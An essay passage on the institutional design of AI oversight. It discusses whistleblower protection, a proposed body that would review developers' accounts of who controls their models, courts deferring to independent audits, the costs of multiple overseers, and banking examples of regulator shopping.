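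When a minister softens a test result in private, outsiders may learn of it only from whistleblowers. An institute's staff need to know which committee they can lawfully tell, and they need to be protected by somebody their superiors cannot dismiss. American civil servants can complain of reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025. Caputo notes that the administration has also created a class of career posts whose holders it can dismiss at will.

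*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small body that would judge only developers' written answers about who controls their models. One question is who outside the company can act if they disagree with a decision. To answer well, a developer would name a person, give a date and a number, and identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. Because the body would not inspect models, a developer could not block its work by refusing access. It would have five to seven members with three-year terms, and no funder could provide more than 20 per cent of its money. It would dissolve after two years if no developer or investment fund took part.

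Rosenbacke and colleagues want regulators to answer the same questions, so the body could also examine overseers. But only its other members could remove a member, which makes it a closed circle of the kind Bendor and Swistak describe. This is tolerable in a body whose only power is to publish. Three of the people behind the proposal also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if the idea is adopted.

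The proposal's best idea for overseers may be that a supervisor should record its decisions not to act, and that somebody should review them. This could catch an overseer that does too little, while most of the other designs catch overreach. Switzerland's financial regulator, for example, worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Caputo would have judges defer to audits instead of to an agency's expertise. His proposal covers AI tools that agencies use, such as one that recommends whether to grant disability benefits, but not developers' models. If an agency documented and tested its tool and obtained independent verification, a court would presume the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

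A legislature could extend this to overseers' tests of frontier models. A judge who cannot assess a cyber evaluation could at least ask whether an independent team had repeated it. Finding such a team would be difficult. Caputo's candidates include inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and the American testing centre, but the centre could not independently audit its own tests. Deferring to auditors would also be dangerous if they relied on the same developer as the overseer for their information, because the court would then accept any resulting mistakes.

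### What the checks cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. Caputo describes a recent American revision of an air pollution standard in which officials took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number. An AI regulator working at this pace would finish its rules after the models they covered had gone out of use.

Having several overseers also lets them blame one another, as when the head of the export bureau referred Congress to the testing centre over the June order. A public record of who made each decision, and who overruled whom, would make this harder.

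Duplicated tests are hardest on small companies. Suppose four overseers each need two engineers for a month. Those eight months of work would take more than 5 per cent of a twelve-person company's annual labour, while a developer with 2,000 staff would barely notice them. Overseers could share results, but would lose some of the independence that justified having four. *Redundant Accountability*, a study of agencies that explain the same conduct to several audiences, accepts that duplication is costly but argues that it may make a complex system more reliable.

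Developers can exploit a system in which several bodies must agree before anyone acts. If three overseers must approve an emergency ban, and each would approve a justified ban 80 per cent of the time, all three will approve it only about half the time. To stop the ban, the developer needs to persuade just one of them. It is usually better to let many bodies expose bad decisions but give very few a veto that could block good ones. In a later paper, Scott argued that regulators tend to have too little power and too much accountability. The American testing centre does have too little power, but it hardly has too much accountability.

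### Whether rival overseers raise standards

Banking offers a good test of whether competition makes overseers stricter. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings each gave the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The rotation revealed this difference without letting banks exploit it, because they could not choose who examined them next.

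Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, could choose its regulator. In March 2007 it changed its legal status and so moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

Rivalry therefore seems to raise standards when somebody other than the developer assigns the overseer. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, the regulator could assign verification organisations in rotation and publish how often each found a serious fault. Because some models are worse than others, an organisation could find faults more often without being stricter, so two organisations should sometimes test the same model. Testing a model twice would be expensive and would expose the developer's secrets to more outsiders.

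In Britain and the United States, a developer can still avoid a strict government tester. If it dislikes UK AISI's findings, for example, it can stop submitting models for testing. But it can avoid the EU's AI Office only by leaving the European market.
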